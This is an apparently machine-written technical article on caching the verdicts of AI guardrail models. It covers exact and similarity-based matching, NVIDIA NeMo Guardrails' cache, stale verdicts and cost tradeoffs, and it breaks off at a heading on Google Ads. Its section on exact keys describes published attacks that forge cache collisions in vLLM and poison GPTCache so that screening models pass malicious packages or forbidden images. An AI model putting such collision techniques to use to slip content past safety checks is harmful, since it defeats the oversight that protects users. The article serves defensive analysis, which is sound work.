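# Caching safety verdicts for language model traffic and the problem of near-duplicates

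## What it means to reuse a safety verdict

A guardrail is a classifier or model that checks a language model's prompts or responses against a policy and allows or blocks them. Its decision on one input is a verdict. Many guardrails are language models themselves, so each check takes computing time and delays the answer. Since users often send the same text, an operator can store each verdict and return it when the same input appears again. Some systems also return a stored verdict for an input that only resembles the earlier one.

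Matching by resemblance is older than language models. Traditional antivirus software compares files with a list of known fingerprints, but malware changes its form. Route Fifty's *Approximate matching can help find needles in haystacks* (2014) reported that one-to-one matching was no longer adequate and that NIST, the US standards institute, was drafting guidance on approximate matching. The resulting document, *Approximate Matching* (Breitinger, Guttman and colleagues, 2014), describes a technique for finding digital objects that resemble each other or that sit inside one another. Related methods now exist for images (perceptual hashes), files and spam (fuzzy hashes) and prompts (semantic caches). Researchers have attacked all of them, and much of what is known about the risks of reusing verdicts comes from that work.

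### One prompt, step by step

A language school might have a chatbot that translates phrases students type. A guardrail enforces the school's policy, which allows translation during practice and forbids it during a test. A student who is practising types "Hello world".

The software first computes a cache key from the text and looks for it among the keys of stored verdicts. NVIDIA's *Memory Model Cache*, the documentation of a cache for guardrail models, describes computing this key by collapsing repeated spaces, trimming the ends, and putting the text through SHA-256, a standard function that turns text of any length into a 256-bit number.

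- If the key is there (a hit), the software returns the stored verdict and the guardrail does not run.
- If the key is not there (a miss), the guardrail runs a full check, and the software acts on the verdict and stores it under the new key.

The first time a student types "Hello world", the lookup finds no entry, which is called a miss. The guardrail checks the message and allows it, and the next student who types the same words gets the stored "allow". The hit rate is the share of lookups that find an entry.

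A verdict applies to the guardrail's whole input, which may include more than the user's words. In the school, that input also includes whether a test is under way. If the cache key covers only the typed phrase, a student who types it during a test gets the "allow" stored during practice, so a reused verdict can be wrong even when the two texts match exactly.

*AgentTrust* (2026) describes software that checks AI agents' commands before they run. To deal with this, the software computes the cache key from both the command and its surrounding context, and its cache entries expire. When a long session has grown only a little since the last check, the model that acts as judge receives the new text and a summary of its previous verdict, then decides again. By default, this applies if less than 20% of the text blocks have changed and all the changes are at the end.

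Context can change a verdict even when it looks irrelevant. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) tested guardrails on queries with retrieved documents attached, as when a chatbot looks up reference material before answering. Adding harmless Wikipedia articles made "safe" verdicts more likely, so the guardrails wrongly blocked fewer harmless queries but also missed more unsafe content. It is therefore unsafe to reuse a verdict on a query alone for the same query with documents attached.

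### Two caches that do something else

A prefix cache, also known as a KV cache, stores a model's intermediate computation. When a new prompt begins with the same text as an earlier one, the model skips the part it has already processed, reads the rest and produces a fresh output. *Beyond Query Similarity* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) points out that these caches depend on shared sequences of tokens, the word fragments that a model reads. An operator can also use a prefix cache inside the guardrail, so that it doesn't have to process its fixed instructions on every call. NVIDIA's *Caching Instructions and Prompts* lists this as a separate option. The guardrail still judges each new prompt, so the operator saves time without reusing a verdict.

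A response cache stores finished answers. AWS's *Lower cost and latency for AI using Amazon ElastiCache* describes one that compares each new question with earlier ones and returns the old answer if the questions are similar enough. For instance, an IT help desk can use one stored answer for two differently worded questions about installing the company's VPN.

A cache looks up verdicts in the same way as answers, but most published measurements concern answers and do not carry over directly to verdicts. A verdict has only two values, so "allow" is right for two unrelated harmless questions that would need different answers. In ordinary traffic, a mistaken match should therefore produce a wrong verdict less often than a wrong answer. This advantage disappears where allowed and forbidden inputs look alike, and those are the inputs for which an operator needs a guardrail.

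### Exact and near-duplicate matches

An exact-match cache reuses a verdict only when two inputs are identical, possibly after a fixed clean-up. With NVIDIA's clean-up, "Hello world" typed with three spaces between the words still matches the stored entry for "Hello world", but "hello world" does not, because the clean-up doesn't change capitalization.

In the usual encoding of text, "H" and "h" differ by a single bit, but capitalizing the letter changes about half the bits of the key. NVIDIA's *nemoguardrails.llm.cache.utils*, a reference page for the function that computes the keys, gives a value for "Hello world" that starts with 64ec88ca. HashiCorp's *sha256 Function* gives a value for "hello world" that starts with b94d27b9. The full values differ in 135 of 256 bits, about as many as for two unrelated texts.

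Cryptographers call this the avalanche effect, and they design for it. In its strict form, flipping one bit of the input should flip each bit of the output with a probability of 50%. Comparing two keys then doesn't reveal how close their inputs were, which makes it very hard to adjust one input until its key matches another's. A collision is a pair of different inputs with the same key. Any function that maps long texts to short keys must have some collisions, but a good cryptographic hash makes them infeasible to find.

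A near-duplicate match reuses a verdict when the new input differs slightly from a stored one under a stated measure of similarity. A cryptographic hash is useless for this because similar inputs, such as "Hello world" and "hello world", need keys that are close together, a property called locality. NIST's glossary defines one such key, a *similarity digest*, as a compressed representation of an object's features that is suitable for comparison with other digests from the same algorithm. For prompts, the usual choice is an embedding, a list of numbers that a model assigns to a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.

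Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Similarity to Vulnerability*, write the rule for a match as

sim(k₁, k₂) ≥ τ

where k₁ and k₂ are the embeddings of the two prompts, sim measures how similar they are, and τ is the similarity threshold. They treat such keys as a form of fuzzy hash and show where the difficulty lies. Locality brings the hits, and locality is also the opposite of the avalanche effect that protects against collisions. An operator cannot have both in full. The same conflict arises in some newer designs that share a model's intermediate computation between prompts of similar meaning, so a KV cache is free of it only as long as it insists on identical text.

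### What the threshold does

Lowering the threshold produces more hits, but also more false hits, which return a verdict or response that is wrong for the new input. Raising it reduces false hits but leaves more near-duplicates unrecognised.

AWS measured the tradeoff between hit rate and accuracy on 63,796 chatbot queries and paraphrases of them. At a similarity threshold of 0.99, the response cache answered 23.5% of queries, and 92.1% of those answers were right. At 0.75 it answered 90.3%, with 91.2% right, and at 0.5 it answered 94.3%, with 87.5% right. Lowering the threshold from 0.99 to 0.5 produced four times as many hits but about six times as many wrong answers, up from roughly 1,200 to 7,500. The hit rates overstate how well the method works, since the test set contained paraphrases by design. The error rate at 0.99 is more informative, since about 8% of reused answers were wrong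 even when the embeddings were nearly identical.

A stricter threshold does not remove these errors because right and wrong matches overlap in similarity. Schroeder, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *vCache*, found heavy overlap in 45,000 samples from a classification benchmark, and the best threshold varied widely from one stored prompt to the next. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026) explain in *Similarity Is Not Validity* that if a prompt that needs a different answer scores at least as high as one that could share the stored answer, every threshold that admits the right match also admits the wrong one. They attribute this to the embedding, which compresses a text and can lose the detail that determines the answer. For example, adding a condition to a prompt may change the required answer but barely change the embedding.

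In the worst case, every cache hit is false. *Generative Caching for Structurally Similar Prompts and Responses* (2025) tested caches on 10,000 synthetic prompts that were similar in form but never repeated, so no stored answer was right for any of them. An exact-match cache correctly returned no hits, while GPTCache, an open-source semantic cache, returned only false ones.

A stored entry that matches more prompts than it is right for will produce false hits even without an attacker. Zhang, Liu and colleagues prove that if an entry matches a share h of all prompts but is right for only a share v, at least 1 − v/h of its hits are false. For example, an entry that matches 4% of traffic but is right for only 3% is wrong in at least a quarter of its hits. This is only a lower bound, since an entry that matches few prompts can still match the wrong ones.

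The second version of *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) contains the most direct test of reusing verdicts rather than answers. Yang took 98 agent actions from categories where harmless and harmful actions share the same wording, and gave each one the verdict of its most similar stored case. About 58% of the reused verdicts were correct, roughly the same as always giving the more common verdict. A neural embedding did not help, and restricting reuse to the closest matches never raised accuracy to 95%. Yang chose these categories because they are hard, so 58% is not an estimate of accuracy on everyday traffic. But the reason for the failure is general. An engineer who reads a stored credential to repair a service may type exactly the same command as someone who wants to steal the credential, so any key computed from the command alone would be the same for both.

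Pan and colleagues name other conditions that can change while the wording stays nearly the same, including who has authorised a request and what evidence supports the answer. The school's test mode is this kind of condition.

Operators could have a model confirm each match before reuse. *Asynchronous Verified Semantic Caching for Tiered LLM Architectures* (2026) notes that this adds a model call to many requests and reduces the benefit of caching. The objection is stronger for safety verdicts, because if confirming a match takes as much compute as running the guardrail, the operator may as well run the guardrail.

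### The possible errors and who bears them

A lookup can also fail to recognise a near-duplicate, which is a missed match. The effect of a missed match depends on what happens next. The table uses the two greetings from the school as an example.

| Error | Example | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| False hit on a stored "allow" | A student in a test types "hello world" and gets the verdict stored for "Hello world" in practice. The translation goes through. | The operator, and whoever the policy protects |
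| False hit on a stored "block" | A practising student types "hello world" and gets the "block" stored for "Hello world" in a test. | The student, who did nothing wrong |
| Missed match, full check follows | "hello world" fails to match "Hello world", and the guardrail checks it afresh. | The operator pays for one check and the student waits a little |
| Missed match, no other check | The school only keeps a list of phrases to block in tests. "Hello world" is on it and "hello world" gets through. | The operator, and whoever the policy protects |

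The last two rows describe the same failure in two systems. If a verdict cache backed by a full check misses an altered prompt, at worst the operator has to run the check it would have run without a cache. The guardrail may misjudge the prompt, but it could have done so without a cache too. A stand-alone blocklist has no further check behind it, so it lets through any prompt it fails to recognise.

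Real systems can contain both arrangements. Yang mentions Rebuff and Vigil, two scanners that compare prompts with a database of past attacks, alongside other rules. The first version of AgentTrust allows an action by default when no rule matches and no risk pattern appears, although operators can switch that default to human review. But if the software cannot reach its judge model, it sends the action to review.

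This difference changes what an adversary has to do. An adversary can evade a stand-alone blocklist by altering forbidden content until it no longer matches its entry. Evasion by itself gains nothing against a cache with a full check, because the guardrail then reads the altered input. To exploit the cache, the adversary has to force a match instead, either between a forbidden input and a stored "allow" or between other people's harmless prompts and a stored "block". High evasion rates are therefore a problem for a blocklist but little evidence of weakness in a cache, while a method for producing collisions threatens any system that reuses verdicts by similarity.

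Missed matches are also harder to notice than false hits. *Closing the Operational Gap in Semantic Caching* (2026) points out that an operator can read the hit rate from the logs but can't tell from a miss whether the cache held a valid match. Finding out may require comparing the input with every stored entry. The operator can estimate false hits by running the full check on a sample of hits. Inputs that evade a blocklist are among its misses and look like ordinary traffic.

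Whether reusing a verdict is sound therefore depends on which of these errors an adversary can cause at will and how much the operator gains from the reuse.

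## NVIDIA NeMo Guardrails: reuse on an exact match

NeMo Guardrails is NVIDIA's open-source library for placing checks around a language model. Version 0.18.0 added a cache for the verdicts of guardrail models. In its *Release Notes*, NVIDIA recommends the cache for safety models "where identical inputs are common".

NVIDIA documents the cache for three models. The content-safety model checks for harmful content, the topic-control model checks that a conversation stays on permitted subjects, and the jailbreak-detection model checks for attempts to make the main model break its rules. In NVIDIA's example, all three check the user's message before the main model sees it, and the content-safety model then checks the answer together with the message. One exchange therefore needs four checks, and the library can reuse a cached result for any of them. Caching is off by default, according to NVIDIA's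 settings reference page, *nemo_microservices.types.shared_params.model_cache_config*.

### How the cache keeps and loses verdicts

Each of the three models has its own cache, which holds up to 10,000 verdicts in the example. When a cache is full and a new verdict arrives, the library removes the entry it has used least often. If several entries tie, it removes the one that has gone unused the longest.

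The caches are in the running program's memory, so a restart empties them. Every prompt then needs a full check the first time it appears again.

Large services run several copies of the library on different servers, and each copy builds its own cache. If a load balancer hands requests to the servers in turn, ten servers may run ten full checks on the same prompt before all of them have its verdict. NVIDIA calls this cache fragmentation and describes two remedies:

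- The load balancer can choose the server by hashing part of the request, so that identical requests always go to the same place. When the operator adds or removes a server, some requests move to a different one, and the hit rate drops until the caches fill up again.
- All servers can share one store, such as a Redis database. This requires changes to the library and adds a trip over the network to every lookup.

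Restarts and fragmentation cost time but not safety.

NVIDIA's page also shows a hit rate of 87%, but this comes from a sample log line with 20 hits and 3 misses, which illustrates the format and is not a measurement. The same line counts 21 newly stored verdicts, although the library stores at most one per miss.

### What the key has to cover

Reusing a verdict is sound if a full check would return the same verdict now. An exact-match key therefore has to cover the guardrail's whole input and the versions of the model, policy and settings.

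In the code for version 0.20.0, NVIDIA's content-safety check inserts the user's message into a template and hashes the finished prompt to make the cache key. The template usually contains the policy, since NVIDIA's *llama-3.1-nemoguard-8b-content-safety* describes prompting the model with an instruction and a list of risk categories. The other checks read different text, so their keys cover different text.

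| Check | Text that the key covers |
|---|---|
| Content safety, before the answer | Instructions and risk categories, latest user message |
| Content safety, after the answer | Instructions and risk categories, latest user message, the model's answer |
| Topic control | Topic rules, conversation so far, latest user message |
| Jailbreak detection | The user's message |

Topic control can't classify some messages correctly without the earlier conversation. Suppose the language school allows its chatbot to help only with languages. One student writes that she has to finish her tax return and her Spanish essay. The chatbot asks where she wants to start, and she types "Help me with the second one." She means the essay, so the guardrail should allow the message. Another student mentions the Spanish essay first and the tax return second, gets the same question and types the same reply. He is asking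 for help with his taxes, so the guardrail should block his message.

The code for NVIDIA's topic control puts the whole conversation into the cache key, so the two replies have different keys and the guardrail checks each one. If the key covered only the latest message, the second student would get the "allow" stored for the first.

The content-safety check on the user's message, by contrast, reads only the latest message, so "Help me with the second one" has the same key in both conversations, and the second student gets the first student's verdict. This reuse is sound because a full check would read the same text. With or without a cache, this check can miss a message that is harmful only in light of the earlier conversation.

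Longer keys produce fewer hits. Topic control can reuse a verdict only if the new conversation matches an earlier one from the first message to the last, so most hits probably come on opening messages. The check on the answer can reuse a verdict only if the main model has written the same answer before.

The key contains no information about the user, so all users share the stored verdicts. That is fine if the verdict depends only on the text. If the school let teachers translate during a test, the prompt would have to state whether a teacher or a student was asking, or the operator would need separate caches.

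NVIDIA deliberately gives different inputs the same key only when they differ in spacing alone. Its key function turns indents and line breaks into single spaces. This rarely matters in ordinary sentences, but it can matter in code. In Python, for example, indentation can decide whether a line that deletes a file runs only after the user confirms or runs every time, and both versions of the program can end up with the same key. The key function has an option to leave spacing unchanged, but the content-safety and topic-control checks use the default, which collapses it.

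The developers of the Go programming language wrote a similar cache for a project called Oscar. Its key combines the name of the policy checker with a SHA-256 hash of the policies, the text and, if a model wrote the text, the prompts that led to it (The Go Authors, 2024). Oscar stores its verdicts in a database, where they can survive a restart, so it helps that the key identifies the checker. NVIDIA's library keeps a separate cache for each guardrail and records the model's name with the verdict, not in the key. Neither key changes when a new version of a model replaces the old one under the same name.

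### Stale verdicts and repeated mistakes

A stale verdict is one the guardrail gave under an earlier policy or model and would not give now. NVIDIA's design avoids stale verdicts after most policy changes without extra work. If the school adds a rule to the prompt, every new key differs from the old ones, so lookups no longer find the old verdicts.

A new model is harder to handle. The guardrail model often runs as a separate service, and an operator can replace it without restarting the library. The prompts and keys stay the same, so the cache keeps returning the old model's verdicts. For example, version 3 of NVIDIA's content-safety model added support for multiple languages and may classify a Spanish message differently from its predecessor. Students who send a common Spanish phrase would still get the predecessor's verdict. Changing a setting outside the prompt, such as the limit on the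 length of the guardrail's reply, can cause the same problem.

The cache described in NVIDIA's *nemoguardrails.llm.cache.lfu* sets no expiry date for verdicts. A verdict stays until the operator clears the cache, the program restarts, or the cache fills up and the library removes the verdict to make room. The library removes the least-used entries first, so the stale verdicts that affect the most people stay longest.

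Restarting the library after each update removes every stale verdict, because the library sets up its caches when it loads a configuration, as NVIDIA's reference page for that code shows. NVIDIA's larger NeMo platform partly automates this. According to NVIDIA's *Guardrails Architecture*, the platform identifies each running set of guardrails by a hash of its checks, prompts and models. A changed configuration therefore gets a new set, which should start with empty caches.

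A shared store removes this protection. NVIDIA recommends one partly because a restarted server can load the earlier verdicts, but the server would also load the stale ones. An operator who uses a shared store should include the model, policy and settings versions in the key, or clear the store at every update.

Reuse also repeats verdicts that were wrong from the start. This often makes little difference, because the guardrail would have made the same mistake again. NVIDIA runs the content-safety model at a temperature of almost zero, which removes nearly all randomness from its output, so a second check of the same prompt should give the same verdict.

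Caching makes more difference when the mistake was a matter of chance. Suppose a guardrail wrongly allows a certain forbidden prompt 1% of the time, and users send that prompt 1,000 times. Without a cache, about 10 of the requests get through. With a cache, the first verdict applies to all 1,000 requests, so there is a 99% chance that none get through and a 1% chance that all of them do. The average is 10 in both cases, but with a cache the errors are all concentrated in a rare large failure.

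Software faults can have the same effect. In version 0.20.0, the topic-control check counts any reply other than "off-topic" as on-topic. If the model returns an empty or garbled reply, the library stores an "allow" and returns it for every later identical conversation. The content-safety check had a related problem. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for version 0.24.0 state that the library now reports an error when it cannot interpret the model's reply, whereas it previously treated the check as passed. If an operator keeps stored verdicts through such an upgrade, any mistakes from the old version remain in the cache.

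### When an exact key fails

An exact match is only as reliable as its key. At NDSS, a computer security conference, in February 2026, Wu, Ying and colleagues, in *Cache Me, Catch You*, examined the caches in widely used software for running language models. They write the computation of a key as

k = H(S(d, m), id)

where d is the input, m is its metadata (such as the width and height of an image), S turns both into a string of bytes, id identifies the user or customer, and H is the hash function. They give four rules for a safe cache:

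1. If two inputs produce the same bytes, they must mean the same thing.
2. Different users or customers must get different keys.
3. Different bytes must produce different keys, except with negligible probability.
4. The cache may return an entry only for a match that satisfies the other rules.

NVIDIA's verdict cache follows the third rule by using the full SHA-256 hash. It doesn't follow the second, although sharing verdicts is harmless as long as the prompt contains everything that matters. vLLM, a popular program for running language models, broke the third rule when caching text and the first when caching images. Its caches hold intermediate computation, not verdicts, but a wrong match has a similar result because the model works from something other than its actual input.

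#### A predictable hash

vLLM's prefix cache used Python's built-in hash function, which is fast but not designed to resist deliberate collisions. NIST's *CVE-2025-25183 Detail*, the entry for this fault in the US government's database of software vulnerabilities, explains that Python 3.12 made one of the function's values constant, and therefore predictable. Someone who knew which prompts a service used could prepare a different prompt with the same key, and the model would then reuse computation from the wrong text.

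Such collisions almost never happen by accident. vLLM's advisory, reproduced in CIRCL's *GHSA-rm76-4mrf-v9r8* (2025), estimates one per trillion requests for a cache of 50,000 messages. Wu and colleagues deliberately found one in about 30 minutes on two processor cores, for roughly $0.05. They knew the target prompt and could send ordinary requests to the service, and their prepared entries produced a hit every time. In one test, a language model reviewing code for security problems flagged a malicious package when the cache was empty, but failed to flag it after the researchers had stored a colliding entry.

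OSV's *CVE-2025-25183* (2025), an entry in a database of open-source software faults, rates the severity as low, at 2.6 out of 10, on the assumption that an attack is difficult and does limited damage. The code-review test suggests that this rating is too low for a guardrail model, where a single wrong match can let forbidden content through.

OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-25183* lists vLLM 0.7.2 as the first version with a fix. Wu and colleagues tested version 0.6.4, so their success rate does not apply to an updated system. They report that vLLM first added an option to mix a random number into the hash, and later an option to use SHA-256. They estimate that the random number would raise the cost of finding a collision to about $88 million, and that SHA-256 would require around 2¹²⁸ computations, which is too many to be feasible.

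SHA-256, the stronger hash, takes about ten times as long as the function it replaces, but this adds only 100 to 200 nanoseconds per token, or at most 60 microseconds for a 300-token prompt.

#### An image without its dimensions

The image fault, listed as CVE-2025-46722, shows that a strong hash is not enough. vLLM hashed images with BLAKE3, a cryptographic hash function, but it included only the raw pixel data. It left out metadata such as the image's dimensions and, for some formats, the palette that assigns a color to each pixel value. Two images that look completely different could therefore have the same key, and the model could judge one image from the other's stored data.

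Wu and colleagues demonstrated this with a model that screened posts for a cat lovers' club and rejected pictures of dogs. When the cache was empty, the model recognised the dog in a test photo. When the cache already held a different image with the same key, the model reported no dog and the photo passed. This took negligible effort, since nobody had to search for a collision.

To fix the fault, vLLM now converts every image to the same color format and includes the dimensions in the hash. The hash also includes the shape of videos and other structured data, which had the same problem. NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM, another program for running models, adopted the same method.

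#### What better hashing cannot fix

Wu and colleagues also tested the semantic cache GPTCache, which has no exact key to repair. They stored misleading answers in a simulated customer-service system and sent it 100 genuine customer questions. At GPTCache's default threshold of 0.8, an average of 66% of the questions matched a planted entry. Having a language model review each match lowered the average to 27% but added 0.2 to 3 seconds before the answer began.

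## What reuse saves: the cost of a check and the share of repeated traffic

Each cache hit saves one full check, so the value of a cache depends on how long a check takes and how often the same input comes back. Published times for one check in 2026 range from about 20 milliseconds to 10 seconds. Published repeat rates range from a few percent to around 90%, but the highest rates come from tests built on paraphrases.

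### What a check costs

A guardrail's speed depends largely on how much text it generates, because language models produce text one token at a time. A reasoning guard generates its reasons before its verdict, while a single-pass guard reads the input once and outputs only a score or a single word.

Na (2026), in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, timed a reasoning guard and a single-pass guard on the same graphics card. The reasoning guard generated about 238 tokens per verdict and took 10.12 seconds. Na's single-pass guard, ResponseGuard, took 67.6 milliseconds, about 150 times less. An attached image adds 88 milliseconds.

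The extra time added little accuracy. When the guards judged a model's answers, ResponseGuard scored slightly higher, with 77.3 against 76.6 on F1, a measure that penalises both missed harmful content and false alarms. When they judged users' prompts, the reasoning guard led 78.7 to 75.9, mainly because of images.

Text-only guards gave a similar result. In *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, Na (2026) trained the same base model with and without written reasoning, and the two versions scored 81.35 and 81.42 respectively. LeanGuard, a smaller single-pass guard from the same paper, scored 82.9 and uses about a hundredth of the computation of a reasoning guard. Na doesn't report its running time in milliseconds.

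The fastest times come from Uber, which runs a guardrail in production for its customer-facing AI agents. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) reports a median of 19 to 25 milliseconds per check on a single AI chip, at loads of 5 to 50 requests per second. At the highest load, the slowest 1% of checks took 104 milliseconds or more. The load test covered only the model, so these times exclude network and application delays.

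*No Free Lunch With Guardrails* (Kumar, Birur and colleagues, 2025) reports that small classifiers and commercial moderation services took about 0.04 to 0.36 seconds, while general-purpose models that reasoned about each input took up to 8.9 seconds. The researchers work for a company that sells guardrails.

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) reports that safety reasoning used as much as 16% of total compute in some of the company's launches. Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers, which screen for help with weapons of mass destruction, added 23% to the compute of the model they protected. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that their successor adds about 1%.

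These shares limit how much compute a cache can save. If a tenth of all checks hit a cache that used no compute, OpenAI would save at most 1.6% of its compute. Anthropic would save about 0.1% of the model's compute with the new system.

### How often inputs repeat in real traffic

An exact-match cache that never deletes anything hits on every input except the first occurrence of each distinct input. If N inputs include D distinct ones, the hit rate is 1 − D/N.

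WildChat is a public collection of conversations from people who used GPT models for free in exchange for sharing their data. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) found 2,869,082 distinct conversations among the 3,199,860 in one version. The hit rate for whole conversations would therefore be about 10%. Opening messages must repeat at least as often, since identical conversations begin with identical messages. But this version leaves out 1.54 million toxic conversations, so it is weak evidence about the inputs that a guardrail should block.

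Some harmful prompts may repeat much more often than other traffic. In the data that *Sensitive-Topic Leakage Through LLM Routing Metadata* (2026) analysed, the fingerprints of 61% of the harassment prompts in one part matched those of prompts in another part, so a cache filled from the other part would have recognised them. In WildChat, 88% of medical requests were distinct, so a cache could catch at most 12%. An average over all traffic can hide differences of this size.

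#### Near-duplicates and templates

Near-duplicates are much more common than exact repeats. *From Chat Logs to Collective Insights* (2025) removed near-duplicates from an earlier version of WildChat, which reduced it from about 990,000 conversations to 520,000. In the larger version of WildChat, a filter for repeated seven-word sequences cut the English conversations from 1,016,665 to 247,830.

Much of this repetition comes from templates. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) found one template in as many as 81,196 conversations. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) traced huge spikes in WildChat's later traffic to many prompts that used identical templates for tasks such as translation, so its analysis excludes everything from September 2024 onward.

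A shared template is a poor basis for reusing a verdict, because the text that varies may be what makes a request unsafe. Thousands of students might send the language school "Translate this sentence into Spanish", each with a different sentence. These requests are near-duplicates because most of their words match, but one of the sentences could be a threat. A count of near-duplicates therefore overstates how many verdicts an operator could safely reuse.

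Studies of whether an earlier answer would suit a new question give much lower figures. *SCALM* (2024) examined two collections of chatbot conversations and found that the answer to a similar query would suit 4.5% of queries in one and 7.5% in the other. In tests with a cache of 100 answers, the hit rates were 3.8% and 6.4%.

*MeanCache* (2024) analysed over 27,000 ChatGPT queries from 20 people and found that, on average, 31% of a person's queries closely resembled one of their own earlier ones. The study excluded queries longer than 256 tokens. *A Three-Layer Caching Architecture for Low-Latency LLM Web Search* (2026) found that 15–20% of the queries in a session at a small web search service were near-duplicates. Both figures are based on similar wording, so some of those queries may need a different answer or verdict from the ones they resemble.

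The search service also shows how a hit rate can mislead. Its cache software recorded 2,182 hits and 262 misses, a hit rate of 89.3%. But each message triggers several internal lookups, such as fetching the conversation so far, and these count as hits too. At the time, the part of the cache that stored answers to similar questions was empty because every entry had expired.

#### Long conversations and personal details

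When a guardrail reads the whole conversation, a cached verdict can be reused only if every message matches. Suppose 30% of opening messages repeat an earlier one, and after each match there is a 30% chance that the next message matches too. Then 9% of two-message conversations and fewer than 3% of three-message conversations would produce a hit. The model's replies lower the hit rate further, since the model may answer the same message differently.

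Verdicts on unfinished answers are also hard to reuse. ResponseGuard can check an answer after every sentence and stop it partway through. A ten-sentence answer then needs ten checks, and a cache helps with a check only if the model has previously begun an answer to the same request with exactly the same sentences.

Personal details also make inputs unique. Pal and colleagues describe applications that attach user and session information to each request. If the school's software added the student's name and lesson number to the guardrail's input, "Hello world" would hit the cache only when the same student typed it again in the same lesson.

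### Hit rates in benchmarks

Hit rates on benchmarks are often higher than real traffic would produce. AWS's rate of about 90%, for example, came from a test set of paraphrases. *Cortex* (2025) reports more than 85% for semantic matching and less than 20% for exact matching on the same test questions.

Hit rates fall when a cache must keep its errors within a limit. *Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent* (2026) tested a new cache, Surplus, on three public sets of queries in shuffled order. Its hit rate was 5.71 percentage points higher than that of vCache, an earlier cache with an error limit, and it had 40% more hits. That implies hit rates of about 20% for Surplus and 14% for vCache.

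*Asynchronous Verified Semantic Caching for Tiered LLM Architectures* shows that a strict threshold can miss many valid matches. Its simulated cache held reviewed answers to the questions that made up 60% of earlier requests, with one wording stored per question. With the threshold tuned for an error rate of 1–2%, these entries directly answered 8.2% of later chat requests and 2.2% of later searches. A perfect judge that approved further matches in the background raised the shares to 19.4% and 8.6%.

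### When a cache pays for itself

Suppose a lookup costs L, a full check costs C and the hit rate is h. Without a cache, every request costs C. With a cache, every request costs L, and the share that misses also costs C. The cache therefore saves money or time if

L + (1 − h) × C < C

which simplifies to

h × C > L

If a lookup takes 10 milliseconds and a check takes 20, the cache saves time only when more than half of lookups hit. The table gives the break-even hit rate for guards with the speeds of Uber's guard, ResponseGuard and the reasoning guard.

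| Lookup time | 20 ms guard | 68 ms guard | 10 s guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 ms (exact match in memory) | 0.5% | 0.15% | 0.001% |
| 2 ms (similarity search on the same machine) | 10% | 3% | 0.02% |
| 10 ms (assumed) | 50% | 15% | 0.1% |
| 30 ms (similarity search on another machine) | Never pays | 44% | 0.3% |

The exact-match figure is a generous estimate based on Wu and colleagues' SHA-256 timings. *Category-Aware Semantic Caching for Heterogeneous LLM Workloads* (2025) gives the figures of 2 and 30 milliseconds and puts the break-even hit rate for a 30-millisecond search at 15–20%. By the rule above, this implies that each hit saves 150 to 200 milliseconds, several times as long as a fast guard takes.

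A similarity lookup also has to compute an embedding of the prompt. The small search service, which runs on ordinary processors, takes about 200 milliseconds to embed a web page. A prompt is usually shorter, but on similar hardware the lookup could still take longer than ResponseGuard's entire check.

At a hit rate of 10%, an exact-match cache produces a net saving for all three guards, but a similarity search on another machine does so only for the reasoning guard.

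But a cache that saves more time than it adds may still make no noticeable difference to most users. With 10% exact hits, it shortens the average check by about 2 milliseconds for the 20-millisecond guard, which no user would notice. For the reasoning guard, it saves a second on average, but nine out of ten users still wait the full ten seconds.

#### Adding the cost of false hits

The rule treats every hit as correct. If a share f of all requests gets a wrong verdict from the cache that a full check would have avoided, and each such verdict costs the operator D, the condition becomes

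h × C > L + f × D

D is hard to estimate, but an operator can work out how much checking time the cache saves for each false hit. *TweakLLM* (2025) notes that production systems typically require at least 99% of reused answers to be right. If 1% of hits return a wrong verdict, the operator skips 100 checks for each mistake. That saves 2 seconds of checking with the 20-millisecond guard, 7 seconds with ResponseGuard and 17 minutes with the reasoning guard. Two seconds of computing is a very small saving for letting one forbidden prompt through. Saving 17 minutes might justify a wrong verdict on a mild breach of policy, but hardly on a request for help with a weapon.

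An exact match with a complete key and no stale entries avoids this cost.

### Savings that do not reuse verdicts

Operators can also make the check itself cheaper, so that the guardrail still judges every new input.

Replacing the reasoning guard with ResponseGuard cuts the time per check by a factor of 150. A cache in front of the reasoning guard would need a hit rate of more than 99% to achieve the same average time, even if lookups took no time. The smaller guard also makes mistakes, particularly on images, but it makes them by misjudging the actual input, not by reusing a verdict from a similar one.

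A cascade runs a check that uses little compute on every input and passes only the doubtful ones to a check that uses more. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the approach to a 2001 method for finding objects in images, in which a quick step rejected most candidates. OpenAI does something similar in areas such as biology and self-harm, using small classifiers to select what its reasoning model reviews.

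The first check in Anthropic's new system is a probe, a simple formula that computes a score from the main model's internal values while the model writes its answer. Since the main model has already computed those values, the probe adds almost no computation. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) estimate that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion.

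During a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to a larger classifier. The whole system used about one-fortieth as much compute as a single classifier reading every exchange. A cache would need a hit rate of about 97.5% to match that saving.

Other tests also found that probes need little compute. Anthropic reported in 2025 that a monitor using no more compute than one extra layer of the main model slightly outperformed a separate classifier that added about 25% to the compute. In *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (2026), a probe was more than twice as fast as running even the smallest separate guard before the main model. But a probe needs access to the model's internal values, which an operator who rents a model through an API usually doesn't have.

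A cascade saves little if the first check is often unsure. Na found that ResponseGuard's error rate fell from 17.2% to 5.5% when it deferred the half of cases where it was least confident. If those cases went to the ten-second guard, the average check would take about five seconds. A cache could store the second guard's verdicts, but that guard receives mainly doubtful inputs, where reuse by similarity is least reliable.

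About 93% of the input to Uber's guardrail is instructions and policy text that all requests share. With a prefix cache, the model only has to process the remaining 7%, even for a message that nobody has sent before.

Uber's engineers also considered judging each request by its similarity to stored examples of allowed and forbidden requests, which is close to reusing verdicts on near-duplicates. Pal and colleagues rated this approach the fastest of the four they compared, but low on accuracy. A hybrid that sent only unclear cases to a language model was as accurate as running the model every time, but Uber would have had to maintain both the model and a separate database of examples for each agent. Uber chose to run the model on every request.

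## Google Ads: one verdict applied to many similar images

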